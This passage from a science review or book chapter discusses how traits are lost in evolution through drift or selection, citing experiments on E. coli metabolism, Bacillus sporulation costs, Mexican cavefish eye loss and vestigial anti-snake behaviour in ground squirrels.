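Vaughn Cooper and Lenski published an answer in 2000, after the bacteria had evolved for 20,000 generations. They used Biolog plates, whose wells contain 95 different carbon sources and a dye that changes colour when cells respire. The evolved bacteria respired less than their ancestor on many of these sources. The same abilities had often declined in several populations, mostly while the bacteria were adapting fastest to glucose. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) recounts how their answer later changed.

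Cooper and Lenski attributed this mainly to antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that improves one trait harms another. If the same beneficial mutations had spread in several populations, they would have caused the same side effects, and caused them early, while the mutations were spreading. Neutral decay should be random and slow. The ancestor acquires about one mutation per thousand generations across its whole genome, so a population would have fixed only about 20 neutral mutations by then. Drift could not have spread many slightly harmful mutations either, because the populations cycle between about 5 million and 500 million cells a day. At those sizes, drift can spread only mutations whose effect on fitness is below about two in 10 million.

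In some populations, called mutators, defects in DNA repair had raised the mutation rate about 100-fold. If neutral mutations were responsible for the losses, the mutators should have lost more abilities than the other populations. They had lost somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, tested samples of the same populations from generations 20,000 and 50,000. They repeated the Biolog test and found similar declines, including one on glucose. The glucose result could not be right, because the bacteria's competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70 percent by generation 20,000. The Biolog plates also did not distinguish a population that had evolved the ability to eat citrate, another ingredient of the liquid, from populations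 that could not eat it.

They therefore measured growth directly. A robotic system grew each strain in shaken plates with a single food, in nearly the same liquid as the long-term experiment, and recorded the density of the culture for up to 48 hours. They chose mostly foods on which the Biolog test had found declines in several populations at once, which should have made losses easy to find. Their counts give the number of cases in which an evolved strain grew faster or slower than the ancestor:

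| Strains | Faster at 20,000 | Slower at 20,000 | Faster at 50,000 | Slower at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| All | 165 | 99 | 119 | 167 |

At 20,000 generations, the bacteria had improved on more foods than they had declined on, even though they had not encountered most of these foods for years. By 50,000 generations, the mutators, strains with a raised mutation rate, grew more slowly than the ancestor in three quarters of cases. Five of the seven mutator strains had declined on almost every alternative food. Of the other two, one had become a mutator late and the other lived partly on the remains of dead cells. Strains with a normal mutation rate still grew faster than the ancestor in most cases.

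The change of assay mattered because the Biolog plates had measured a decline unrelated to food. All the populations had become worse at changing the dye's colour in the plates, which are not shaken and so contain little oxygen. That shared decline looked like the parallel loss of many separate abilities, which was Cooper and Lenski's main evidence for pleiotropy. Respiration was also a poor guide to growth. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells respired but did not grow. With such mismatches excluded, respiration still explained only 18 percent of the variation in growth rate.

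The assay explains only part of the reversal. Even in the growth test, the mutators were only marginally worse than the other strains at 20,000 generations. The evidence for mutation accumulation became strong only after another 30,000 generations. One mutator lineage had acquired 627 single-base mutations by generation 40,000, about 15 times as many as the normal rate would produce.

Leiby and Marx then tested whether those mutations behaved like unselected damage. Random changes to a protein tend to make it less stable, and an unstable protein often works better at a lower temperature, so they grew the strains at 30 °C instead of the usual 37 °C. The mutators from generation 50,000 improved relative to the ancestor in 98 cases and got worse in 37. Strains with a normal mutation rate split evenly, 56 to 57. Where a mutator had stopped growing on a food, cooling restored growth in 35 of 61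 cases, compared with 6 of 23 for the normal strains. Mutators from generation 20,000 showed no such pattern, so faulty DNA repair alone does not make cells sensitive to heat.

If the losses were simply neutral, caused by unselected mutations, growth should have declined most on the foods that need the most genes of their own, because more genes could be damaged. Leiby and Marx found no significant relationship between the number of genes and the decline. They suggest that some of the mutations may affect gene regulation, which their metabolic model leaves out. Mutators also acquire beneficial mutations more often, and the side effects of those mutations could explain part of their extra losses.

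Selection does seem to have caused some losses. All the populations lost the ability to use ribose, a sugar, early in the experiment, and many grew more slowly on maltose or not at all. To be certain whether selection caused a loss, researchers would have to insert the mutations into the ancestor one at a time and measure the effects of each. In his 2014 commentary, Cooper accepted that an absence of selection had caused the mutators' broad decline, but he kept pleiotropy as an explanation for some early losses, including those of maltose, galactose and serine.

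Pleiotropy can also improve an unused ability. A mutation that helps a cell import glucose may help it import other sugars through the same system. The bacteria probably use some foods besides glucose. They release acetate as they grow and run out of glucose within hours, so they may well feed on acetate for part of the day. By generation 20,000, growth had improved most consistently on acetate.

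Maddamsetti (2022), in *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, later followed mutations in the same populations through 62,750 generations. He expected purifying selection to be strongest on the enzymes at the centre of metabolism and on those that act on only one substance. The evidence was mixed, and the enzymes that selection protected differed from one population to another. Relaxed selection can therefore leave different genes unprotected, even in matching flasks with the same food.

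### Loss of sporulation in *Bacillus subtilis*

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can lose a more elaborate trait, the ability to form spores. When a cell runs out of food, it can turn into a spore, a dormant form that survives heat, radiation and long starvation. Cells don't need this ability in a laboratory where researchers keep providing fresh food.

Heather Maughan and her colleagues grew populations of *B. subtilis* for 6,000 generations without selection for sporulation. Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007), in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation*, used simulations and regression to work out why sporulation had decayed in five of them. Neutral mutation was enough to explain the loss in four populations, and they found evidence that selection had helped in the fifth.

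Neutral loss within 6,000 generations is surprisingly fast. About a fifth of the bacterium's genes take part in sporulation or are active during it. At the species' measured mutation rate, a line of cells should acquire one base change in those genes about every 3,500 generations. If the fraction of changes that disable a gene is as small as in the *Lucifuga* calculation, a gene would break only about once in 49,000 generations. That fraction comes from fish and may be too low for bacteria, but the resulting estimate is about eight times as long as 6,000 generations. A likely explanation is that the mutation rate rose, as it did in many of the *E. coli* populations. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* describes a strain from earlier work of this kind that had lost sporulation and acquired mutations in its DNA repair genes.

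The cause of a loss can also depend on the environment. In *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis*, Maughan, Callicotte and colleagues (2006) studied the ability to grow in minimal medium, where a cell has to make most of its own building blocks. All their populations, in both environments, lost this ability. The pattern of loss pointed to selection in one environment, but they could not establish the cause in the other.

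### What a spore costs

None of these experiments measured how much energy sporulation takes. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, estimated it in molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. They combined data on which genes are active at each stage, how many copies of each protein a cell makes and how much ATP it takes to build them. They counted both the ATP a cell uses directly and the value of the raw materials it could have used for growth.

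Making a spore takes about 2.4 billion ATP, and turning it back into a growing cell takes another 6.8 billion. The total of 9.2 billion is about a tenth of what a cell uses in one generation. Most of it goes to making proteins.

Forming a spore is also slow. It takes 8 to 10 hours, whereas a well-fed cell can divide every half hour to an hour. The cell is committed to forming the spore after about two hours, when it has already used 85 percent of the resources needed to make the RNA and proteins. If food returns soon afterwards, neighbours that did not start a spore have a long head start.

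Forming a spore saves energy only if the famine lasts long enough. A cell that stays active without growing uses about 1.2 billion ATP an hour at 20 °C, so the spore starts to save energy after 7.7 hours. But starving cells can reduce their consumption, which lengthens this time to 77 hours if they cut it tenfold and 32 days if they cut it a hundredfold.

Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, starved the bacteria for a shorter time than that. They grew four cultures in a liquid that encourages sporulation and moved a thousandth of each to fresh liquid every 56 hours, 11 times, or about 110 generations. The cells had at least 32 hours after growth stopped, long enough to finish a spore. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling.

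By the end, colonies that made few spores dominated every culture. All five sequenced isolates with reduced sporulation had a mutation in the phosphorelay, the chain of signalling proteins that starts the process. Four of the mutations were in the same gene, *kinA*, each at a different position. Deleting *kinA* cuts sporulation to about 9 percent of normal. Drift cannot explain the mutants' takeover. In 110 generations, a given line of cells has only about a 3 percent chance of a base change anywhere in the sporulation genes. To grow from one cell in a million to half the culture in that time, a mutant needs an advantage of roughly 13 percent per generation, so the disadvantage of sporulating was far too large for drift to mask.

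Each culture also kept a minority of cells that made spores faster than before. Some of these had no new mutations, so their behaviour had changed without a change in their genes. Reduced sporulation evidently gave the greatest advantage when most cells still made spores, or at least its advantage was too small to eliminate the faster spore-makers in 110 generations.

Other laboratory strains show a similar pattern. *Genomic Signatures of Strain Selection and Enhancement in Bacillus atrophaeus var. globigii* reports 38 mutations in laboratory lineages of *B. atrophaeus*, a harmless relative that the military used as a stand-in for anthrax. Nine of the mutations are in genes that regulate sporulation or the end of growth. Fewer than 5 percent of *B. subtilis* genes are regulatory, so chance would put no more than about two there. In *Evolving a plant-beneficial bacterium in soil vs. nutrient-rich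 liquid culture*, another spore-former, *Priestia megaterium*, became much less fit in most soils after fewer than 200 generations in rich liquid, and may have lost some of its ability to make spores. But bacteria grown in rich liquid do not always lose this ability. In the domestication study, *B. subtilis* kept it, and a mutation in a regulator only changed how efficiently it sporulated.

Differences in how often the cells made spores may explain why these losses were fast while those in Maughan's populations appeared neutral. A cell is at a large disadvantage if it starts a spore at the wrong moment. A cell that grows without interruption keeps the sporulation genes switched off, and its only burden from them is copying their DNA at each division.

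Karakoç and colleagues also estimated this smaller, constitutive cost. Building one unit of DNA takes about 50 of the 94 billion ATP a cell uses per generation, so deleting one unneeded unit gives the cell an advantage of s ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Whether selection can act on that advantage depends on 2Ns in bacteria, which carry one copy of each gene, rather than the 4Ns used for a fish. For *B. subtilis*, with an estimated effective population size of 61 million, 2Ns is about 0.07, far too small for selection to matter. Deleting 1,000 units, roughly one gene, raises 2Ns to about 65, which makes the deletion 65 times as likely to fix as a neutral mutation.

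Deletions arise less often than single-base changes, and long ones are especially rare. Karakoç and colleagues allowed for both and found that deletions about as long as a gene should still fix more often than neutral base changes. The margin is uncertain because their results give a deletion rate of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per site, while their methods give that number for insertions and deletions together and put deletions alone at half of it. But a deletion of that length almost always destroys a gene, whereas most single-base changes leave it working, so the comparison may understate how much deletions contribute to gene loss.

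Selection this weak is also slow. A deletion with an advantage of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would need about 70 million generations to spread through a population of 61 million cells, or some 9,000 years of continuous growth at 1.16 hours per generation. Selection this slow could not have contributed to any of the laboratory losses, but the groups that lost sporulation in nature, such as the *Staphylococcaceae*, had far longer. Sporulation probably originated nearly three billion years ago. The calculation assumes that the cells never need a spore while the deletion spreads, and one severe famine in that time would favour the cells that had kept the genes.

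## Did cavefish lose their eyes through drift or through selection?

Cave-dwelling Mexican tetras may have lost their eyes through drift, because mutations that damaged the eyes did no harm in the dark, or through selection, because fish with smaller eyes left more young. The German geneticist Horst Wilkens has defended the drift explanation for about 50 years, but his view is now in the minority. In Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes* (2025), a researcher says most people agree that a fish must gain something by losing eyes it doesn't need.

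### An eye that forms and then dies

A cavefish embryo forms a lens and an eye cup, much as a river fish does. The eye cup would normally become the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. According to *Lens apoptosis in the Astyanax blind cavefish*, the lens cells begin to die about 40 to 42 hours after fertilisation, once the embryo has hatched. The retina and the rest of the eye then degenerate. When researchers transplanted lenses between cave and river embryos, they found that the lens dies because of something in the lens itself, not in the tissue around it.

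The retina keeps producing new cells after that, but they die so quickly that it doesn't grow (reviewed in Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023, *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*). Adult cavefish also have a smaller optic tectum, the part of the brain that handles signals from the eyes.

If selection removed the eyes, it may have acted on them directly, because they use energy or are easily injured. Or it may have favoured mutations that improve something else, such as the sense of taste, and damage the eye as a side effect. In a river, that damage would stop such mutations from spreading.

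If cavefish lost their eyes through drift, cave populations should have picked up some variants that enlarge the eye, and interbreeding with sighted river fish should easily undo the loss. If selection acted against the eyes themselves, nearly all the cave variants should make them smaller. If eye loss was a side effect of selection for another trait, the variants that shrink the eye should also improve that trait.

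### Which way the cave variants push

Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007), in *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, crossed fish from the Pachón cave with river fish, then bred the offspring with one another to produce 539 grandchildren with random mixtures of cave and river DNA. By checking which stretches of DNA were more common in fish with small eyes, they could locate regions of the genome that affect eye size. They did the same for melanophores, the cells that contain dark pigment.

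Protas and colleagues found 12 regions of the genome that affect the size of the eye or its lens, and in all 12 the cave version made it smaller. Of 13 regions that affect the number of melanophores (pigment cells), the cave version lowered the number in eight and raised it in five. They concluded that selection had reduced the eyes, while pigment had declined mainly through drift or as a side effect of selection on something else.

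Random mutations probably shrink an eye more often than they enlarge it, which makes 12 reductions out of 12 more likely under drift. If nine in ten mutations shrink the eye, drift alone gives that result in 28 percent of cases, compared with one in 4,096 if shrinking and enlarging are equally likely. Culver and colleagues raise this objection, noting that the difference between eyes and pigment may reflect which kinds of mutation arise and not whether drift or selection fixed them.

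Pigment is also a poor baseline for neutral evolution, because vision affects it. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* reports that loss of vision makes hybrids between cave and river fish darker. Some cave variants may therefore seem to add pigment only because they impair vision. The study also suggests that early cavefish grew darker as their eyes failed, and that selection then reduced the pigment because it took energy to make.

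A larger study gave the same lopsided result for eyes. Richards, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Cave evolution on repeat*, crossed one river female with a male from each of three caves: Pachón, Tinaja and Molino. The Molino fish descend from a different river lineage than the other two. Among 1,328 grandchildren, the researchers found 16 regions that affect eye size. They counted each cave's contribution to each region separately, and the cave version shrank the eye in 30 of 31 cases. Drift could still explain this if most mutations that affect eye size shrink the eye. If nine in ten do, drift would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in six.

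Seven of the 16 regions affected eye size in both lineages. The rest were specific to one lineage or one cave, which fits the finding that crosses between fish from different caves can produce offspring with working eyes. Theory predicts reuse of the same regions when selection has to maintain cave variants despite gene flow from river fish. The reuse could also mean that only certain parts of the genome can shrink an eye without doing other harm, which would be true under drift as well.

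### What an eye costs in the dark

Critics of the selection explanation used to argue that building an eye takes hardly more energy than building the tissue that would otherwise fill the socket, and that the cavefish embryo builds most of the eye anyway. Protas and colleagues replied that maintaining an eye takes more energy than building one. The retina uses more energy for its size than almost any other tissue, and it uses about 50 percent more oxygen in the dark than in the light, because its cells use energy to stay ready to respond. These cells also replace about a tenth of their light-catching discs every day.

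In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) estimated that the eyes and optic tectum account for 15 percent of resting metabolism in a sighted Mexican tetra weighing 1 gram. At 8.5 grams, they account for 5 percent, because eyes and brain make up a smaller share of a larger body. Losing vision therefore saves the largest share of energy in young fish.

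How much this saving improves fitness depends on how scarce food is. Charles Breder, who observed the fish in their caves in the mid-twentieth century, doubted that they lacked food. Culver and colleagues answer that conditions may have been different when the fish arrived, and that food is effectively scarce in the dark because it is harder to find.

Wilkens rejects the energy argument more broadly. In *Mechanisms of Regressive Evolution*, a chapter of a 2017 book he wrote with Ulrike Strecker, he points to cave animals that suck sap from tree roots. These animals live in the dark but are not short of food, because the trees grow in sunlight, and their eyes have shrunk too. He also complains that the energy argument does not account for the loss of behaviours that fish no longer perform in the dark, such as schooling. A behaviour that an animal never performs uses little energy, so saving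 energy is unlikely to be why it was lost.

These objections show that saving energy can't explain every case of trait loss in caves. It may still have mattered in the Mexican caves, and the objections don't apply to other forms of selection.

### Taste buds, jaws and hedgehog signals

The best-known version of the side-effect explanation involves hedgehog proteins, which cells in an embryo use to signal to one another. These signals help shape structures along the middle of the body, including the jaws, teeth and taste buds. They also counteract *PAX6*, a gene important for the eye. In cavefish embryos, the gene *sonic hedgehog* is active across a wider area than in river fish.

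Yamamoto and his colleagues raised hedgehog activity on one side of river-fish embryos, which suppressed eye development there. They later found that changing the activity early in development also alters jaw size and the number of taste buds. In river fish with an added *sonic hedgehog* gene that responds to heat, either the eyes degenerated or the taste buds increased, depending on the temperature. Culver and colleagues consider this perhaps the most direct evidence that one gene links the two traits, but they add that nobody knows whether the signal is naturally strong enough in cavefish to have these effects.

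Even if it is, the idea also requires that selection for better feeding was the main cause of eye loss, and the genetic crosses only weakly support that. Six of the 12 genomic regions that Protas and colleagues linked to the eyes overlap with regions linked to jaws, teeth or taste buds. The other six account for more of the variation in eye size, 23 percent against 9 percent for the overlapping ones. Hybrids with smaller eyes tended to have more taste buds, but the correlation was weak (−0.17) and not statistically significant in 117 fish. The hedgehog genes and *PAX6* also seemed unlikely to carry the responsible mutations themselves, although a mutation elsewhere could still raise hedgehog activity. Protas and colleagues concluded that the trade-off could not be the only cause.

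The 2026 crosses provide similar evidence. None of the 16 eye regions overlapped with a region for larval food intake, and only one overlapped with a region for sleep. In the Molino cross, fish with smaller eyes ate slightly less, the opposite of what we would expect if smaller eyes came with better feeding. However, Richards and colleagues did not measure jaws or taste buds, which hedgehog signals affect.

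The evidence of a benefit is firmer for a different sense. Many cavefish swim towards vibrations in the water, which they detect with small sense organs in the skin, some of which sit where the eye would be. Fish that do this strike at more prey in the dark than fish that don't. In hybrids, eye size, the number of these organs in the eye socket and the attraction to vibrations are correlated, and the genetic regions linked to all three traits cluster at two places in the genome. Either the same genes affect all three traits, or separate genes lie so close together that fish usually inherit them as a set. Either way, selection for finding prey could shrink eyes as a side effect.

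The clearest case of one gene with several effects is *oca2*. Mutations in this gene make some cave populations albino, and different caves have different deletions in it. When researchers disabled *oca2* in river fish, the fish lacked the dark pigment melanin and slept less. The gene shows signs of selection in several caves, which makes drift an unlikely explanation for albinism there. Sleeping less might give a fish more time to feed, but nobody has shown that it helps in a cave. Disabling *oca2* doesn't make the eyes smaller, so mutations in this gene can't explain eye loss.

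### Immigrants from the river

Sighted fish still enter many of the caves and breed with the blind ones, which is a serious problem for the drift explanation. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues modelled the consequences of this interbreeding in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* (2017).

Suppose one gene has a working version and a version that causes blindness. Let q be the frequency of the blindness version in the cave and Q its frequency in the river, where selection keeps it rare. In each generation, a fraction m of the cave's adults come from the river, and a fraction μ of working copies mutate into blindness copies. With no selection in the cave, two things change q:

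change in q ≈ m(Q − q) + μ(1 − q)

Immigration pulls q towards the river's value, while mutation pushes it up. They balance when

q = (mQ + μ) / (m + μ)

Cartwright and colleagues take Q = 0.01 and μ = 10⁻⁶ as reasonable values. If m = 0.001, which is one immigrant per generation in a population of 1,000, then

q = (0.00001 + 0.000001) / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.011

The blindness version stays at 1.1 percent however long the fish live in the cave. For it to pass 50 percent without selection, the immigration rate would have to be below about one in a million, or one immigrant every thousand generations. Estimates of the actual rate run from 0.0001 to 0.01, at least a hundred times too high. Drift makes the version's frequency fluctuate in a small population but doesn't change the average. Cartwright and colleagues got nearly the same results when they simulated caves connected to the river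 only by occasional floods.

Time is a smaller obstacle to drift. A completely isolated population would eventually go blind through mutation alone. A neutral gene variant that causes blindness, starting at a frequency of 1 percent, would reach an average of 17 percent after 175,000 generations, roughly the age recent genetic studies give for the cave populations. If mutations in any of dozens of genes can damage an eye, drift could have done some harm in that time. Cartwright and colleagues assumed the fish had been in the caves for about 5 million generations, so the newer dates make neutral loss harder than they thought.

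They then calculated how strong selection would have to be to overcome immigration. If each copy of the blindness version adds the same amount to fitness, it becomes the majority version once s exceeds about 4m, where s is the advantage of a fish with two copies. For a recessive version, which has an effect only in fish with two copies, s has to be about 25m. At a frequency of 1 percent, only one fish in 10,000 has two copies, so selection has almost no effect on it. Drift is essential only in this situation, because it can raise a rare version to the frequency at which selection takes over.

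Because eyes depend on many genes, selection has to be stronger. With k genes of equal and additive effect, s must exceed 4km, where s is now the advantage of a fish with every blindness version over a fish with none. For the 12 regions that Protas and colleagues found, the minimum s is 48m, or about 0.005 to 0.5 for m between 0.0001 and 0.01. Raising the blindness versions to 90 percent would take an s about five times as large.

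The lower end of that range is modest, since an s of 0.005 spread over the 24 copies of 12 genes is about 0.0002 per copy. The upper end would be extreme, though selection in new environments can be strong. Cartwright and colleagues cite estimates of 0.13 to 0.16 for sticklebacks, which lose their armour in lakes. The answer depends heavily on m, so the model's weakest point is that nobody knows how many river fish entered the caves over the period of eye loss.

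At El Sótano del Toro, cavefish have kept the cave form despite a massive influx of genes from river fish, according to Policarpo, Rétaux and Casane (2024). Without selection, the cave form should have faded as those genes arrived.

### Do sighted fish die sooner in the dark?

If selection is this strong, sighted fish might do visibly worse than blind ones in a dark tank. Cartwright and colleagues cite a 1967 experiment by Sadoglu that found no difference in survival between the two forms. *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae* describes a later experiment under harsher conditions. The researchers crossed cave and river fish to get larvae with eyes of various sizes. They kept some in the light and others in the dark, and gave them about five brine shrimp each every third day. After ten days, only 15 percent of the 200 larvae were alive. The survivors' eyes averaged 0.219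 millimetres in the light and 0.230 in the dark, a difference well within chance. If small eyes had helped greatly in the dark, the dark-raised survivors should have had smaller eyes than the light-raised ones.

These results are evidence against a very large advantage, at least early in life. If half of the blind fish survived a test and the survival rate of sighted fish were a third lower, a few hundred fish would be enough to show the difference. But at the low end of the range Cartwright and colleagues calculated, about 50 percent of one group and 49.75 percent of the other would survive, and detecting that difference would take more than half a million fish in each group.

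*Phenotypic plasticity as a mechanism of cave colonization and adaptation* reports that unfed Pachón larvae survived better than unfed river larvae in both light and darkness. After 18 days, eight of 36 Pachón larvae were alive in the dark, compared with two of 36 river larvae. But when the researchers fed the larvae, the river larvae survived better. Cavefish differ from river fish in metabolism and other traits, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in survival comes from their eyes.

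Laboratory tanks would also miss any selection caused by fish leaving the cave. In 1925 the British zoologist Ray Lankester proposed that cave animals are blind because those that can see swim towards the light and leave, so the ones with poor sight produce the next generation. In the model, this acts just like selection against eyes, and even a 2 percent excess of departures among sighted fish would considerably help blindness evolve. Fish often do move from the caves to the surface. The idea would explain why sighted fish survive well in dark tanks, and it doesn't require food to be scarce or eyes to use much energy. But Cartwright and colleagues don't provide measurements of whether sighted fish leave more often.

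### Sweeps, and how a bottleneck can imitate them

Selection also leaves traces in DNA. When a beneficial variant spreads quickly, the DNA next to it spreads too, because chromosomes have had little time to exchange pieces. Nearly every fish then has the same sequence in that region. Geneticists call this a selective sweep.

Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, sequenced 248 fish from 18 caves and eight river populations. (Rachel Moran, the lead author here, is not the Moran who measured how much energy vision uses.) They scanned the best-sampled populations for selective sweeps in windows of 5,000 bases. On average, 21 percent of the windows showed a sweep in cave populations and 14 percent in river populations. In a typical cave, about 3,700 genes, or 14 percent of the total, lay in sweeps that were absent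 from river fish of the same lineage.

They also estimated the ages of swept variants in genes related to eyes, pigment, metabolism and other cave traits. The average ages were between 150,000 and 190,000 generations. The fish entered the caves about 160,000 to 190,000 generations ago by their estimate, which assumes one generation a year. Variants for lost traits were about as old as variants for gained traits. Many of these variants were probably already present in the river, so selection would not have needed new mutations to act on. Of 760 genes with sweeps in three caves from both lineages, 53 percent best fitted a model in which selection acted on existing variation, and 40 percent best fitted a model of new, independent mutations.

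Genes with sweeps only in caves are slightly more common in the regions known to affect eye size. Those regions contain 26 percent of these genes, compared with 23 percent of all the fish's genes. With so many genes, that difference is far too large to be chance. But the regions are broad, and most of the genes in them probably have nothing to do with eyes.

A larger problem is that a population bottleneck, a period when very few individuals survive or breed, can leave a pattern in DNA similar to a sweep's. If a handful of river fish founded a cave population, many stretches of DNA would each come from a single ancestor, and the descendants would be nearly identical there even without selection. The dates don't help separate the two explanations, because the cave populations shrank at about the time they entered the caves.

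Moran and colleagues reply that their method allows for this. They trained a machine-learning program on genomes simulated with and without selection, and the simulations included each population's estimated history of growth and decline. They also repeated the scan with the same history for every population, and the cave populations still had more sweeps. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how well the simulated histories match the true ones. If the real bottleneck was narrower than estimated, some of the supposed sweeps are due to chance. They also note that the share of genes they found under selection, 14 percent, is similar to the share in domesticated lineages. But those lineages have often been through bottlenecks too, so the comparison is less reassuring than it seems.

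Richards and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, later used a stricter filter. They counted a sweep in a cave population only if the program found it under both a cave history and a river history. In the regions they had mapped for eyes, sleep and feeding, only two genes had sweeps in all three caves and in neither river population, and neither gene was in an eye region. Sweeps in individual caves were still common. In 29 of the 31 regions, 7 to 47 percent of the genes had a sweep in at least one cave but not in the rivers.

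So selection may have acted on the same regions of the genome in different caves but usually not on the same genes. Richards and colleagues suggest that each region contains a cluster of related genes with effects of various sizes. They add that differences between the caves' histories may have hidden some shared sweeps.

### Stop codons and small populations

The best evidence for drift comes partly from the same research group. In *Population Genomics of Premature Termination Codons in Cavefish With Substantial Trait Loss*, Roback, Ferrufino and colleagues (2025) searched the genomes of 138 of these fish for mutations that put a stop signal in the middle of a gene. They found 4,366, in 3,398 genes. In river populations, fewer than 2 percent of these mutations had reached a frequency of 80 percent or more, compared with 7 to 30 percent in cave populations.

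To find out whether this required selection for the mutations, they simulated one chromosome in the Pachón population. The real chromosome has 20 such stop signals, seven of them at high frequency. When the simulated mutations were all neutral, 155 accumulated, so selection must remove most of them in reality. A model in which they ranged from nearly harmless to very harmful, with an average s of −0.3, came close to the real numbers. Roback and colleagues then changed only the population size:

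| Effective population size | New stop signals that reached high frequency |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 8,500 | 45% |
| 32,000 | 11% |
| 250,000 | about 0% |

The estimated population size is 32,000 for Pachón and 250,000 for a river population. This difference is enough to explain why cavefish have more high-frequency stop signals, even if none of them is beneficial. Some earlier studies estimated the Pachón population at only 1,000, but Roback and colleagues doubt it is that small, because the mutations would then have to be even more harmful to match the data. The larger estimate also matters for the eye, because selection can act on much smaller advantages in a population of 32,000 than in the population of 1,000 that Cartwright and colleagues simulated.

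But most of these stop signals probably have little to do with eye loss. Genes that contain them are less likely than other genes to lie in the regions linked to eye size. These genes also tend to have many similar copies elsewhere in the genome and to be active in few tissues, so losing one often does little damage. In the caves where the stop signals occur, the genes that contain them are no more likely than others to lie in a sweep.

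One exception is a stop signal in *pde6c*, a gene that light-sensing cells need. When the researchers disrupted this gene in river fish, the larvae had smaller eyes and often failed to follow moving stripes. Stop signals in a few other genes, including one for the lens and one for the retina, lie in sweeps. Selection may have favoured more of these stop signals than the scans can detect, because a broken gene keeps accumulating mutations that blur the traces of an old sweep.

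### Blind fish with working vision genes

Drift and selection may explain different losses, so both explanations can be right. In *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates*, the 2020 study that dated the Cuban cavefish, Policarpo and colleagues also examined 85 vision genes in the blind Pachón fish and found only one disabled. The fish must have lost its eyes long before its vision genes decayed.

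This is easier to understand if eye loss came mostly from changes in when and where genes are active. Of 793 genes that showed repeated selection in caves, Moran and colleagues placed the most likely target of selection in the protein-coding sequence of only 11. In most of the others, it was in a part of the gene that doesn't code for protein. A change there can stop an eye from developing while leaving every protein working. Once the eye is gone, the genes that served only the eye can decay neutrally, as they probably did in the marsupial mole. Rétaux and Casane (2013), in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, had already concluded that drift and selection acted together.

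Even so, one broken gene is surprisingly few. At the rate Policarpo and colleagues calculated for the Cuban fish, 85 useless genes should accumulate about 11 losses in 175,000 generations. Some of the genes may still have a use outside the eye. The cave population may also be much younger than most estimates suggest. Culver and colleagues mention one study that puts its split from river fish as little as 20,000 years ago. At one generation a year, that date would predict about one broken gene, but it would also leave drift even less time to remove the eyes.

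Immigration could also explain why broken gene copies are rare, since river fish that keep bringing in working copies would keep broken ones rare however old the population is. Cartwright and colleagues' equation gives neutral variants a frequency of 1.1 percent, so a fish would have on average 0.9 broken copies in a single set of 85 genes. The close match is partly luck, because the 1 percent frequency in river fish is an assumption. But the same immigrants also bring in the variants for large eyes, and the Pachón fish are still blind.

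## Why do some useless traits persist, and can lost ones return?

Rattlesnakes prey on California ground squirrels, and squirrels that live among them have some resistance to the venom. The Lake Tahoe basin has had no predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. Lahti and colleagues report that the squirrels there have lost nearly all their resistance but still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. The Arctic ground squirrel has lived without snakes for about 3 million years. It has no resistance and inspects a rattlesnake in a relaxed posture, with no sign of recognising a predator.

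In *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) review many cases like this, in which a behaviour outlasts its use. They say that the California squirrel populations living without snakes have done so for between 70,000 and 300,000 years, and that all the anti-snake behaviours have persisted to some degree. Some of these squirrels are even wary of sticks that look like snakes.

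Neutral decay alone could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a squirrel generation lasts a year and a gene has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of acquiring a disabling mutation. A useless gene then has a 93 percent chance of still working after 70,000 years, but only a 5 percent chance after 3 million. If snake recognition depends on just a few genes of its own, its survival at Lake Tahoe needs no special explanation. The venom resistance disappeared faster than neutral decay would explain, so it probably reduced the squirrels' fitness, perhaps because their bodies have to maintain it all the time. But the two species differ in many ways besides the time since they last met snakes, so this comparison can't prove that time made the difference.

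### The trait may still be useful

The simplest reason for a trait to persist is that it is still useful. The bushcricket that no longer listens for mates may still use its hearing to detect bats. Animals that have lost one predator often have others, and in tammar wallabies a single predator species can be enough to maintain antipredator behaviour. Plants that have spread beyond the range of their usual herbivores may keep general-purpose defences such as tannins, because these also deter new herbivores.

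A trait that seems useless can still have a use that is hard to spot. According to Rayner and colleagues, newer evidence suggests that baleen whales conserve energy by migrating long distances. Biologists once proposed that the whales migrate out of an old habit, formed when oceans were smaller and their feeding and wintering grounds were closer together.

One test of whether a trait is really useless is to look for purifying selection on the genes behind it. Dodder (*Cuscuta*) is a parasitic plant, yet its photosynthesis genes appear to be under strong purifying selection. The genes must still be useful, though the test can't show whether the plant needs photosynthesis itself or something else the genes do. A structure with no remaining use should also vary more from one animal to another and match less well between the left and right sides, as unused wings and rudimentary digits do.

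### Shared genes and shared nerves

A useless trait can also persist because it shares genes with a useful one. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy. They thought it especially likely for behaviour, since the same nerves and hormones serve many behaviours, but noted in 2009 that nobody had demonstrated it directly in a natural population.

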